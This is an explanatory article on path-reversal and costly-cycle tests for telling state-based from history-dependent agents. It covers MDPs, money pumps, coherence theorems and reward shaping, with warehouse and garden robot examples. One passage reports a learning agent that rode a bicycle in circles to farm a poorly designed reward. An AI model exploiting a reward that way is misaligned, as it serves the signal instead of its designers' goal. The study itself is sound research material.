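# Path-Reversal and Costly-Cycle Tests for Telling State-Based from History-Dependent Agents

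## State-based and history-dependent agents, and the two tests

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot, or a computer program. A state-based agent cares only about what condition the world is in. For example, someone who wants milk in the fridge may not mind which shop it came from. A history-dependent agent also cares how the world got into that condition. Someone who is boycotting the supermarket would mind if the milk came from there, even if it were the same milk.

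The difference between state-based and history-dependent agents matters because some well-known arguments about rational choice depend on it. According to those arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will give away its money trade by trade and get nothing in return. But whether it really gets nothing depends on what it cares about, which two kinds of test are meant to reveal. A path-reversal test brings the agent to the same state by different routes and compares what it does next. A costly-cycle test offers the agent a series of moves that it must pay for and that lead back to where it began.

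### A robot, two rooms and a promise

Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes from room A to room B. It can go through a hall or across a yard, and it can turn back at any point. The *environment state* is the tester's description of the world at one moment, which here consists of the locations of the robot and each box. It leaves out the robot's own memory. An *action* is something the robot can do in a given state, such as driving into the hall or putting a box on a shelf. The *history* is everything that has happened up to now, including past states, actions, observations and payments. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions from start to end. For example, "room A, hall, room B, box on shelf, stop" is roughly one trajectory, and the same trip through the yard is another. The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each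 situation.

The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor, which usually makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" describes the world, not the agent's preferences. It means that "the future is conditionally independent of the past given the present state" (*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). For example, if the robot is in room B holding a box, what happens when it lowers its arm does not depend on how it entered the room.

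An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state, but often it can't. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only clues about the state, such as a camera image of a dark room. It has to keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and revise that belief after every action and new clue. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the ordinary MDP as the special case in which the clue is the state itself.

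One robot, the delivery robot, wants only for the boxes to be on the shelf in room B. A second, the promise robot, wants this too, but it also wants the firm to keep its promise to a customer that her boxes will travel through the hall. If one of her boxes comes in across the yard instead, it may still be dry, undamaged and on the right shelf, so that a photograph of room B would show nothing wrong. The delivery robot then leaves the box where it is, while the promise robot takes it back to room A and brings it through the hall.

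The delivery robot has a *state-based preference* because it ranks its options by the states they lead to, whatever came before. The promise robot has a *history-dependent preference* because its ranking of the same two options (leave the box, or fetch it back) changes with the past even when the state and the robot's beliefs are the same. If rain in the yard had soaked the box, the case would separate the two kinds of preference much less clearly, since a wet box is a different state and the delivery robot might object to it too.

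### The $150 round trip

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes a less tidy case in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). An agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco, so it has spent $150 to end up where it started.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, had used this kind of trip as an example of incoherence. Coherence here means obeying a set of axioms, and Ngo used the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms as a representative set. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer X to Z (transitivity). Two further axioms, continuity and independence, govern choices between gambles. An agent that obeys all four acts as if it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and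 always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. An agent that breaks them risks becoming a *money pump*, which accepts a series of trades that each seem fine to it and ends up with what it started with, but less money.

If the agent's preferences are over states, the round trip does convict it. Write v(F), v(J) and v(B) for the value in dollars that it puts on being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and suppose that it could always have stayed put for free. Paying for the three legs then requires

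- v(J) − 50 ≥ v(F)
- v(B) − 50 ≥ v(J)
- v(F) − 50 ≥ v(B)

Adding these inequalities cancels the cities' values and leaves −150 ≥ 0, so no fixed values for the three cities can satisfy them all. This holds even if a city's value includes what the agent can expect to gain later from being there. In Ngo's version, the utility of a state is a fixed amount for the state itself plus the expected value of the best course of action from there.

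This result depends on the fares. If travel were free, the sum would be 0 ≥ 0, and an agent that valued all three cities equally could travel between them forever without contradicting itself. This is a *tie*, where either choice is consistent with the agent's preferences. A tie between equally valued cities can't explain why an agent would pay $50 to leave one for another.

If an agent has preferences over trajectories, paying to go round a cycle doesn't show that its preferences are inconsistent. It may prefer going round the cycle to keeping $150. People make the same kind of trade when they pay for a holiday and then come home. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, imagines an airline saying "Aha, I money pumped you!" to a passenger who has paid to end up back home, and the passenger is not worried.

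### Any behavior maximizes something

If preferences can be over trajectories, the traveler's behavior can be described as maximizing a utility function, but so can any other agent's. Ngo credits Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, with the point that whatever an agent has done, some utility function gives the highest utility to exactly the trajectories in which it did those things. For any policy that settles on one action in each situation, we can define a function that gives a trajectory utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy picks after the history up to that point, and utility 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always gets utility 1, the maximum.

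A robot that drives into the same wall all day perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest utility to driving into that wall. Watching the robot for longer or reading its entire program won't help, because the recipe starts from the full policy, which already covers whatever the robot does next. A tester therefore learns nothing from "it maximizes utility" until someone has restricted what the utility is about. The axioms don't supply that restriction, because they apply to preferences over a set of outcomes that can be either momentary states or whole trajectories. As Ngo points out, no coherence theorem requires the outcomes to be states.

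John Wentworth and David Lorell dispute this criticism in *a simple toy coherence theorem*. They write that coherence was always about "utility over some specific stuff". Their theorem concerns an agent that values only the state at some final time and gets no reward before then. Under that restriction, some policies are optimal only if the agent is indifferent between all final states. They also grant that if the agent can receive arbitrary rewards at earlier steps, every policy is optimal for some nontrivial set of rewards. The two sides seem closer than their tone suggests, since Wentworth and Lorell assume the restriction and Shah and Ngo want to know what justifies it.

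One possible justification is knowledge of how the agent came about. An engineer who trained the warehouse robot only on where the boxes ended up has some reason to doubt that it likes moving in circuits. But this evidence is specific to that robot and its training, and doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

Preferences about trajectories can be reasonable, so we cannot dismiss them as silly and restrict utility to states. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants her book to find at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can settle whether she succeeded, because in 2700 there may be no trace of whether anyone opened the book in 2650, or somebody may have faked the records. Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety. She would not be satisfied by playing the final note while falsely believing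 that she had already played the rest. Adding her memories to the state would therefore not make her preference state-based, because she could remember playing the song without having played it.

Ngo thinks most people are history-dependent some of the time. Keeping a promise, or refusing to lie even when a lie would produce a better result, is about what a person does along the way. He also mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services, each with limits on time and resources that can't be expressed in terms of a single state of the world. Ngo has since added a note that he is no longer confident his two definitions of coherence, one over states and one over trajectories, are useful, though he stands by the broad thrust of the essay. His doubt doesn't affect the arithmetic of the round trip.

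### The two tests

In a *path-reversal test*, the tester brings the agent to the same environment state by different routes, or by the same steps in the opposite order, and then offers it the same choice each time. For example, the robot might move a red box and then a blue one into room B, or the blue one first. Either way it ends up beside two boxes on a shelf, and the tester records what it does next. The test targets *separability*, the principle that a choice depends only on what can still happen and not on how the agent reached the choice. The delivery robot should act the same way after both routes, unless its options are tied. The promise robot may act differently, but only if the routes differ in something it cares about. Its promise to the customer doesn't cover the order of the boxes, so reversing that order would not reveal that it is history-dependent, but comparing a route through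 the hall with one through the yard would.

In a *costly-cycle test*, the tester offers a sequence of paid moves or trades that return the agent to its starting state, lets it decline each one, and records whether it pays for the whole cycle. The San Francisco trip is such a cycle. An agent that completes it has not behaved like one with fixed values for the three cities and a liking for money, but it may simply enjoy train rides rather than have a history-dependent preference. An MDP can assign rewards to steps as well as states, so an agent that gets $60 worth of pleasure from every ride will follow the rule "from each city, buy a ticket to the next" indefinitely. Its choice in San Francisco is the same whether it has just arrived from Berkeley or has lived there for years, so a path-reversal test would show nothing unusual, which is a good reason to run both tests.

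### History in the policy without history in the preference

A tester who sees the robot act differently after different routes learns something about its policy, but not necessarily about the preference behind it. In general, a policy maps the full history of observations to action probabilities, and it is Markov if only the latest state matters (*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard result that when the agent can see the full state of an MDP, the optimal policy is a function of the latest state alone. When part of the state is hidden, past observations become useful evidence about it, even to an agent that doesn't care about the past.

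In this example, room B has two shelves, one full and one free. The delivery robot can see which is free through a window in the hall, but not from the yard. It gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on the free shelf and 0 if the box falls off the full one. Stopping to check which shelf is free reduces the reward by 0.2. When the robot comes through the hall, it has seen which shelf is free, so it goes straight there and gets 1, where checking first would get it 0.8. When it comes across the yard, it checks, because guessing would get it only 0.5 on average and checking gets it 0.8.

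The boxes, the shelves and the robot's position are identical in the two cases, but the robot acts differently. Its preferences are the same as before, and the difference between the routes disappears if someone tells it which shelf is free. A careless tester would still report a history-dependent preference. Telling the promise robot about the shelves, however, would not stop it from taking the customer's box back to room A. The tutorial describes the usual formal treatment, in which the agent's belief becomes part of the state. The POMDP then becomes an MDP again, and the two arrivals in room B count as different states.

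Belief is only one way the past can affect a policy. Many learning agents use recurrent neural networks, which *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a common way to handle partial observation. These networks carry internal activity from one step to the next, and that activity can affect a choice even after the information in it is no longer relevant. An agent may also try the shelf it did not use last time as a form of *exploration*, which means acting to gain information or experience rather than for the action's immediate value. Or it may choose at random between options it values equally.

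The opposite mismatch is also possible. If a machine in the hall stamps every box that passes, the promise robot can check for the stamp instead of keeping track of routes. Its policy then depends only on the present state of the boxes, although what it wants is still a fact about the past. To a tester, the robot will appear to sort boxes by their markings if the state description includes the stamp, and to treat identical boxes differently if it doesn't.

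## Choosing the state description and saying what each hypothesis forbids

Whether a robot looks state-based or history-dependent can depend on what the tester counts as part of the state. A tester who includes enough of the robot's history in the state can make any history dependence disappear, so neither test is very informative until the tester has settled on a state description.

### Writing the history into the state

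Replacing each state s with the pair (s, h), where h is everything that happened on the way there, removes history dependence. If an agent acts differently in room B depending on whether it came through the hall or the yard, those two arrivals now count as different states, so its preferences are over states. But no two routes lead to the same state under this description, so there are no routes for a path-reversal test to compare. The agent also can't return to an earlier state, so there are no cycles to test.

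Physical states differ even when the tester does nothing to distinguish them. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo points out that the traveler who pays $150 for the round trip never returns to quite the same San Francisco, because she is slightly older and perhaps sunburned, the sun has moved, and she remembers the trip. If all these differences count as differences in state, no series of choices can be inconsistent. People usually ignore such differences when they judge each other's consistency. Ngo would call you inconsistent if you refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, even though you now remember refusing. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory.

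The same difficulty arises in ordinary human choices. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a case from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to going to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice explains that staying home makes him look like a coward only if he could have gone mountaineering. If we split "home" into two outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. But if we may always split outcomes in this way, transitivity rules out no preferences, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

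Broome suggested two remedies. We could count outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other, or we could split outcomes however we like but require indifference between the parts unless it is rational to care about the difference. Either way, someone has to judge what it is rational to care about, which is hard for a tester who doesn't know the agent. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, which his story implies he does. Mamou objects that nobody can offer Maurice that choice. He also invents Mauricette, who has the same cycle because going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her cycle seems as reasonable as Maurice's, but her story doesn't imply the preference Dreier asks about.

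*Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the problem by defining a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". A theorist can stipulate what the agent cares about, but a tester needs the test because they don't already know.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. The frame includes the boundary between agent and environment, and which goals we count as meaningful. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for the two tests. If a firm wants to know whether its robot will undo deliveries that look fine on camera, the state description should include only what the camera can record, because a finer description would change the question being tested.

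Money pumps need a state description that leaves out the agent's past trades. In the discussion under *a confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong post, one commenter defends the money-pump argument but grants that it assumes past trades don't affect whether the agent wants the next one. This is a substantive assumption about the agent, though the commenter thinks it is safe for people.

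### What to put in the description

As a rule of thumb, the description should include whatever affects the actions the agent can take next or their outcomes, and leave out anything that only records how the agent reached its current state. Money, time, supplies that run out, wear on the agent, and memory are hard to classify.

Money needs different treatment in the two tests. In a path-reversal test, the robot should arrive with the same amount by both routes, because a robot with $5 left may refuse a toll that it would pay if it had $500. In a costly-cycle test, the amount has to differ between start and finish. If money is part of the state, a traveler who leaves San Francisco with $1,000 and comes back with $850 hasn't returned to her starting state. Her trip is then a mistake only if she would rather have more money than less. That is a safe assumption about most people, but less safe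 about a program that has never had any use for money. For this test, it is simpler to leave money out of the state and count the payments separately.

The time remaining affects what an agent with a deadline chooses. The delivery robot may set off for a far shelf ten minutes before the warehouse closes but choose a near one when only two minutes are left. Both routes in a path-reversal test should therefore leave it the same amount of time. A cycle also takes time, so an agent that completes one should be compared with an agent that waits at the starting point for just as long.

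A robot can look history-dependent if the state description leaves out supplies that run out. If there is one spare battery in the hall, a robot that came through the hall may have taken it, and may then choose differently from a robot that crossed the yard because it can drive further. Wear can have the same effect. If the yard has damaged a wheel, the robot may avoid a ramp for a state-based reason, so the tester should either record the damage or replace the wheel before offering the choice.

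Memory is the most awkward item, because an agent's memory is physically part of the world. Ngo thinks arguments about coherence have to include memory in the state. Otherwise an agent that goes from a good place to a bad one and back, just to learn something, would count as incoherent. But if the tester includes everything the agent remembers about its route, the two arrivals never count as the same state, so the test can't be run. The usual compromise is to leave memory out of the state and rule out its effects separately.

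To do this, we must decide where the agent's memory ends and its environment begins. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work by Jiang, in which a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes. We could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. If we choose only the last few layers, the activity of the earlier layers is part of the environment, so two routes that leave different activity in those earlier layers end in different states.

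The tester should choose the state description before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to split whichever state gave the embarrassing result, as Maurice did.

### Four hypotheses

Once the tester has a state description, "the agent cares about states" can still mean several things. Write s₀, s₁, …, sₙ for the states the agent passes through, aₜ for its action at step t, cₜ for what it pays at that step, m for the money it has at the end, and γ for the discount factor. The agent maximizes the expected value of U, which could be any of these:

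- **(a) Final state:** U = u(sₙ, m), where u rises with m
- **(b) State rewards:** U = Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ) − cₜ]
- **(c) Transition rewards:** U = Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − cₜ]
- **(d) Trajectory utility:** U = u(s₀, a₀, c₀, s₁, a₁, c₁, …, sₙ), where u can be any function

The delivery robot fits (a), since it cares only about where the boxes end up. A cat that likes a warm room fits (b), because it values every minute there. The passenger who enjoys train rides fits (c), and the promise robot needs (d). State rewards are transition rewards that don't depend on the action or the next state, and transition rewards are a special case of trajectory utility.

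| Hypothesis | Allows strictly opposite choices at one state? | Allows a paid cycle? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Final state | No | No | Delivery robot |
| (b) State rewards | No | No | Cat in a warm room |
| (c) Transition rewards | No | Yes | Passenger who enjoys train rides |
| (d) Trajectory utility | Yes | Yes | Promise robot |

The answers about opposite choices assume that the agent has the same beliefs, money and time left after both routes. The answers about cycles assume a deterministic world that the agent knows and in which it can wait without penalty.

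Under (b) and (c), the total utility of an agent that has reached state s at step t is what it has collected so far plus γᵗ times the value of what comes next. The first part is the same for every option it now has, so it can't affect which option is best, and the second part doesn't depend on the route. Under (a), the same options lead to the same final states with the same money, so the route makes no difference there either. An agent that strictly prefers the left door after one route must therefore strictly prefer it after the other. If the doors are tied, it can still choose differently, so the tester needs to break ties, for example with small prices.

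Neither test can tell (a) from (b). To distinguish them, the tester could offer a slightly more expensive route on which the agent spends longer in a pleasant room before reaching the same final state. An agent that cares only about the final state would refuse to pay extra for it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows when a utility over whole histories reduces to a sum of rewards for single steps. If the reward can depend on the entire history, this is always possible, because we can define the reward for each new step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. This is equivalent to writing the history into the state. If the reward can depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth condition in addition to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Under this condition, putting the same step in front of two histories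 multiplies the difference between their utilities by a number from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

The promise robot fails this condition. Suppose it values a kept promise at 1 and a broken one at 0, and an extra trip to fetch a box subtracts 0.2. If the box hasn't crossed the yard, leaving it on the shelf is worth 1 and fetching it back for another trip is worth 0.8, a difference of 0.2. If we add a yard crossing to the start of both histories, leaving the box is worth 0 and fetching it is still worth 0.8, a difference of −0.8. The crossing has multiplied the difference by −4. Under the condition, an added first step may shrink the difference or remove it, but can't reverse the robot's preference.

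A tester with many observed choices can check them against (c) by computer. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that takes a ranking of trajectories in a finite world and either finds transition rewards that produce that ranking or determines that none exist. The algorithm solves a set of linear inequalities and runs in polynomial time.

They also give an example where the result depends on the state description. On a grid where the state is the agent's position, no transition rewards can make "always move in the same direction" better than every other way of behaving. But if the state also includes the direction of the last move, a reward of 1 for every move in that direction is enough.

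### Why state rewards rule out a paid cycle

Under the final-state hypothesis, an agent that pays to leave room A and come back could have waited in A for the same length of time. It could then have taken the same actions afterward and reached the same final state with more money.

State rewards need a longer argument, because the agent might enjoy the rooms it passes through. Suppose it goes on forever, with γ less than 1, and can wait in any state for free while collecting that state's reward at every step. Suppose also that its best plan from s₀ starts with a lap of k steps that returns to s₀ and includes at least one payment. Let V be the value of the best plan from s₀, and let L be the discounted rewards of one lap minus its discounted payments. After the lap, the agent is back at s₀ with the same endless future as before, so

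V = L + γᵏV, which gives V = L / (1 − γᵏ).

Lapping forever also has this value, so if one lap is optimal, lapping forever is too. Continuing to lap must also be optimal from every state along the way, because otherwise the agent could improve its plan when it reached that state.

Now take the lap's highest-reward state, and call its reward r*. Waiting there forever is worth r* / (1 − γ). If the agent keeps lapping instead, it never collects more than r* at any step and pays on every lap, so it ends up with less. Lapping from this state is therefore not optimal, which contradicts what we just showed, so no optimal plan can include a paid lap.

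For example, suppose three rooms give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, with a penalty of 0.5 for each move and γ = 0.9. Starting from the room with reward 3, cycling through all three rooms forever has a discounted value of about 15.4, while staying put has a value of 30. A robot that starts in the room with reward 1 should therefore accept the penalty to reach the room with reward 3, and then stay there.

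The result is the same if the agent has a fixed number of steps and no discounting. It could skip the lap and use the steps it saves to wait in the best state its plan visits. If that state is only on the lap, the agent should stay there when it first arrives.

The proof depends heavily on free waiting. The commenter under *a confusion about preference orderings* imagines preferring a green shirt on weekends and a red one on weekdays, and paying $1 to swap every Saturday and Monday. If the state includes the day of the week, these preferences fit (b), but they still lead to a paid cycle every week. Wearing green on a Saturday might be the best state, but nobody can stay in it because the day changes whether or not they pay. A costly-cycle test therefore needs a starting state that the agent can stay in.

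### Getting paid to go in circles

Transition rewards allow costly cycles even when waiting carries no penalty. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters room B, each move between A and B carries a penalty of 1, and waiting gives 0. Each lap then yields a net reward of 1. If the robot discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the value of a lap depends on where it starts. From B, the robot takes a penalty of 1 now and gains 2 at the next step, so the lap is worth −1 + 2γ, and it goes round only if γ is greater than one half.

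This has happened with a real learning agent. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. The circling earned reward, but a tester who knew nothing about the training might have taken it for confused preferences.

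*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a way to add rewards without making it worthwhile for an agent to go in circles. The method assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and gives the agent an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 0 in room A and 3 in room B, and γ = 1, the robot gains 3 when it enters B and loses 3 when it leaves. The extra rewards cancel over a lap, leaving the robot with a net loss of 2. They don't change which policies are optimal, because they lower the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). An agent with state rewards plus these extra rewards therefore still has no reason to accept a loss to complete a cycle.

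The proof against costly cycles would fail if a tester turned the bonus for entering B into a state reward by adding a state called "has just entered B" that is worth 3. The robot can't stay in that state, which is the same reason the proof fails with the shirts.

### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem in *a simple toy coherence theorem* covers a narrow version of the final-state hypothesis, with no payments and no rewards before the end. The world is deterministic, and the agent can see its current state. The agent's action may depend only on that state and the time, so the agent has no memory of its own.

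Suppose at some time the agent could be in state X or state Y, and that from either one it can move to J or K. The policy moves to J from X but to K from Y. Wentworth and Lorell call this an *inconsistent revealed preference*. If the policy is optimal, the choice at X means that J leads to a final state at least as good as any that K leads to, and the choice at Y means the reverse. The final states that the policy reaches from J and from K must therefore be equally valuable.

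Several such pairs can form a chain. If the first final state is as valuable as the second, and the second as the third, then all three are equally valuable. The theorem is that if these chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent indifferent between them, and otherwise it is also optimal for some agent that is not indifferent. To construct that agent's values, we group the connected final states, rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others, and give higher-ranked groups higher values.

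One example is an agent that can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Whichever state it is in, it chooses that state over all the others, so it can be optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. This agent would look sensible in a costly-cycle test because it never incurs a cost.

An inconsistent revealed preference is different from a path-reversal result because it compares choices from *two different states*. A path-reversal test compares choices from *one state* after two histories. This matters once the steps themselves have costs or rewards. Write V(J) and V(K) for the value of continuing from J and from K, and r(X, J) for the reward of moving from X to J, and so on. If we leave out discounting, moving to J from X and to K from Y requires

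- r(X, J) + V(J) ≥ r(X, K) + V(K)
- r(Y, K) + V(K) ≥ r(Y, J) + V(J)

Both can be true if J is easier to reach from X and K is easier to reach from Y. A robot that goes to the nearest charger will use one charger from the hall and another from the yard, and its preferences are still consistent. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by setting all rewards before the end to zero. In a path-reversal test, X and Y are the same state, so the rewards for the next step are the same after both routes. A strict preference for J after one route and for K after the other would then be a contradiction even if every step has a reward.

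We also can't use their theorem to interpret a path reversal, because it assumes a policy that depends only on the time and the current state. Such a policy gives the same action at a given time and state, whatever route led there. Wentworth and Lorell note that an agent that keeps track of its uncertainty would probably need memory separate from the state, and that hiding part of the state from the agent "completely destroys the proof".

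If the state includes the whole history, the theorem rules out no policy. X and Y would never lead to the same J, because J would include the route that led to it. No policy could then reveal inconsistent preferences, so every policy would be optimal for some set of values that are not all the same.

### How much memory a preference needs

A tester doesn't have to choose between including all of the history and including none of it, because most of the past makes no difference to what an agent wants. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, defines the part that does. His decision maker chooses how much to consume in each of a finite number of periods, while the physical state changes by chance. Its preferences can depend on everything that has happened so far. Haskell merges two histories if

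- they end in the same physical state,
- the decision maker values every future plan equally after either history, and
- the two histories still count as equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

The third condition deals with differences between histories that happen to cancel out. Compared with another history, one might make the future slightly better if it rains tomorrow and slightly worse if it doesn't, so that every plan has the same value today under both. The two histories would still differ tomorrow, so Haskell treats them as distinct.

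After all the merging, only the memory that the preferences require remains. Haskell proves that this memory is the coarsest possible, meaning that any other summary of the past that lets the decision maker evaluate plans step by step must make at least the same distinctions.

By the same idea, the delivery robot in the warehouse needs no memory, because all histories that end in the same physical state merge. The promise robot needs to remember whether it still has to bring each of the customer's boxes through the hall, but not the order of the boxes. The author who wants a reader every year for a thousand years needs to remember whether any year has passed without one, and whether anyone has read the book yet this year. We can call a preference state-based, relative to a given physical description, if it needs no memory beyond that description.

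This memory can include distinctions that a path-reversal test would miss. Haskell treats two histories as the same only if the agent gives each plan the same *value* after both, which is stricter than requiring it to *rank* the plans in the same order. Suppose an agent judges its life by the total reward from beginning to end. It values every plan more highly after a good year than after a bad one, so its memory must distinguish the two years. But it chooses the same plan after both, so a path-reversal test, which only observes choices, would not detect the difference. Finding a reversal with beliefs and options held equal therefore shows that the preferences need some memory, but they may still need it if the test finds no reversal.

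The memory can also leave out things the agent needs to act. A robot that came through the hall and took the spare battery may have the same preferences as one that came across the yard, but it has more options. Haskell says the state must then include whatever determines the options, even if the preferences don't depend on it. Some of the memory may hold beliefs rather than tastes, and he gives conditions for separating the two.

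All of this depends on the description of the physical state the tester started with. If that description includes the stamps from the hall, the promise robot needs no memory either.

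## How to test one state reached by two routes

Most of the work in a path-reversal test is in making sure that the routes leave nothing behind except a different history.

### The procedure

1. Fix the target state and the two options, X and Y, that the agent will have there.
2. Build two or more routes to that state. They have to differ in something the agent might care about, such as crossing the yard instead of the hall.
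3. Equalize what the agent has when it arrives, including its money, battery charge, supplies and remaining time.
4. Assign each run, or each person, to a route at random.
5. Offer X and Y in the same way after every route. If the options appear on a screen, vary at random which one is on the left.
6. Compare the choices. A program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances needs only one run per route. With people, or with a program that chooses partly at random, compare the shares that choose X.

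Random assignment matters because when agents pick their own routes, the groups can differ from the start. Suppose cautious people climb to a roof by the stairs and reckless people by the fire escape, and everyone then chooses between a safe bet and a risky one. The fire-escape group will probably take more risks because its members were already reckless, not because they took the fire escape.

The test also needs a control group that faces the choice with no history. For a robot, this means switching it on in the target state. Without this control, a tester can't tell which of the two routes changed the agent's choice, and will miss any effect that both routes share. If 70% of agents choose X after either route but only 40% choose it with no history, comparing the two routes alone would show no difference.

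This control is easy to confuse with a comparison between what people plan and what they do. In *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000) gave people a decision tree with a gamble at the top. At each stage, people could stop and take a payment, or pay a trivial amount to try to climb further. They made a *planned* choice about the gamble while still at the bottom, a *final* choice after climbing to the top, and an *isolated* choice when the computer showed them only the top of the tree.

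Comparing final with isolated choices is a path test, because the options are the same and only the route to them differs. Comparing planned with final choices tests whether people stick to their plans. Someone who plans to refuse dessert and then eats it has broken the plan, but may not care about the past at all. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) reported the first experiment of this kind. Planned and final choices differed significantly, while final and isolated choices did not.

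### Four ways to build the routes

The tidiest design uses the same steps in opposite orders, as with the red and blue boxes in the warehouse. Each step happens once on either route, so time and battery use are mostly the same. But the design works only if both orders lead to the same state. If the robot stacks the boxes instead of placing them side by side, the box it moves first ends up at the bottom, so the final states differ. The design also can't detect a preference that doesn't depend on the order of the steps, such as the promise robot's.

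Comparing a direct route with a detour gives the tester more freedom, because almost anything can happen on a detour. The detour also takes longer and uses more battery. The tester can recharge the robot that took the detour and make the one that took the direct route wait, but then waiting is part of that robot's history, and some agents may dislike waiting. An uneventful detour of the same length is a better match for an eventful one.

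In a third design, chance decides what happens before the choice. One person has good luck, another has bad luck, and both then face the same options. This suits experiments on people, who often react to luck and can't be reset. Winnings from the first stage must not carry over. If bad luck can end the game early, some participants will never reach the choice, so the tester will need many more participants than recorded choices.

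In a software environment, the tester can save the target state to a file and load it after each route. The environment is then the same after both routes, even in details the tester forgot to list. But the agent may notice if the clock jumps back or a box disappears from its arms, so each route should end close enough to the saved state that loading it changes little. Loading the file doesn't reset the agent's memory, which needs separate controls.

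### A robot on nine squares

Suppose a garden robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, and in the target state it is in the middle square. If it moves right and then up, it crosses a paved square. If it moves up and then right, it crosses a square of a neighbor's lawn, and the neighbor has asked anyone who does this to ring a bell afterward. The robot leaves no mark on the grass. From the middle square, it can move right to a charger or up to the bell, and then the run ends.

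Both routes take two moves, but a robot with a front will arrive facing up after crossing the paving and facing right after crossing the lawn. This could matter if turning uses battery, so the tester should turn the robot to face the same way each time.

Now put three robots through the test:

- The charging robot values the charger at 5 and the bell at 1, whichever way it came.
- The polite robot has the same values after crossing the paving, but values the bell at 9 after crossing the lawn.
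- The indifferent robot values both at 5, and breaks ties by repeating its last move.

The tester runs each of them with no bonus, with a bonus of 2 for going to the bell, and with a bonus of 2 for going to the charger.

| Robot | Route | No bonus | Bonus on bell | Bonus on charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Paving | Charger | Charger | Charger |
| Charging | Lawn | Charger | Charger | Charger |
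| Polite | Paving | Charger | Charger | Charger |
| Polite | Lawn | Bell | Bell | Bell |
| Indifferent | Paving | Bell | Bell | Charger |
| Indifferent | Lawn | Charger | Bell | Charger |

Without a bonus, the indifferent robot's choice depends on the route as reliably as the polite robot's. More runs wouldn't tell them apart, because the indifferent robot breaks ties systematically. With a bonus, the indifferent robot goes wherever the bonus is, while the polite robot still chooses differently after the two routes.

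### Breaking ties with a price

The same method works with money. Suppose an agent that came by route 1 still picks X when Y carries a $2 bonus, and an agent of the same kind that came by route 2 still picks Y when X carries the bonus. Write v₁ and v₂ for the dollar values that the agent puts on the options after each route. Then

- v₁(X) ≥ v₁(Y) + 2
- v₂(Y) ≥ v₂(X) + 2

After route 1, the agent values X at least $2 more than Y, and after route 2 it values X at least $2 less. The difference has therefore changed by at least $4. An indifferent agent would have taken the bonus both times, so indifference can't explain the result.

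This assumes that the agent wants the money. An agent that is indifferent between the bell and the charger but ignores every bonus could produce the same pattern, so the tester should raise the bonus until the agent switches. The switching points also show how much the history matters. The charging robot switches to the bell once the bell's bonus exceeds 4, whichever way it came. The polite robot does the same after crossing the paving, but after crossing the lawn it leaves the bell only if the charger's bonus exceeds 4. This shift of 8 in its switching point is how much more it values the bell after crossing the lawn.

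Trying several sizes of bonus can also reveal a preference too weak to reverse a choice on its own. If the polite robot valued the bell at 4 after crossing the lawn, it would go to the charger after both routes, and the basic test would miss its history dependence. A bonus of 2 on the bell would reveal it by changing the robot's choice after the lawn but not after the paving.

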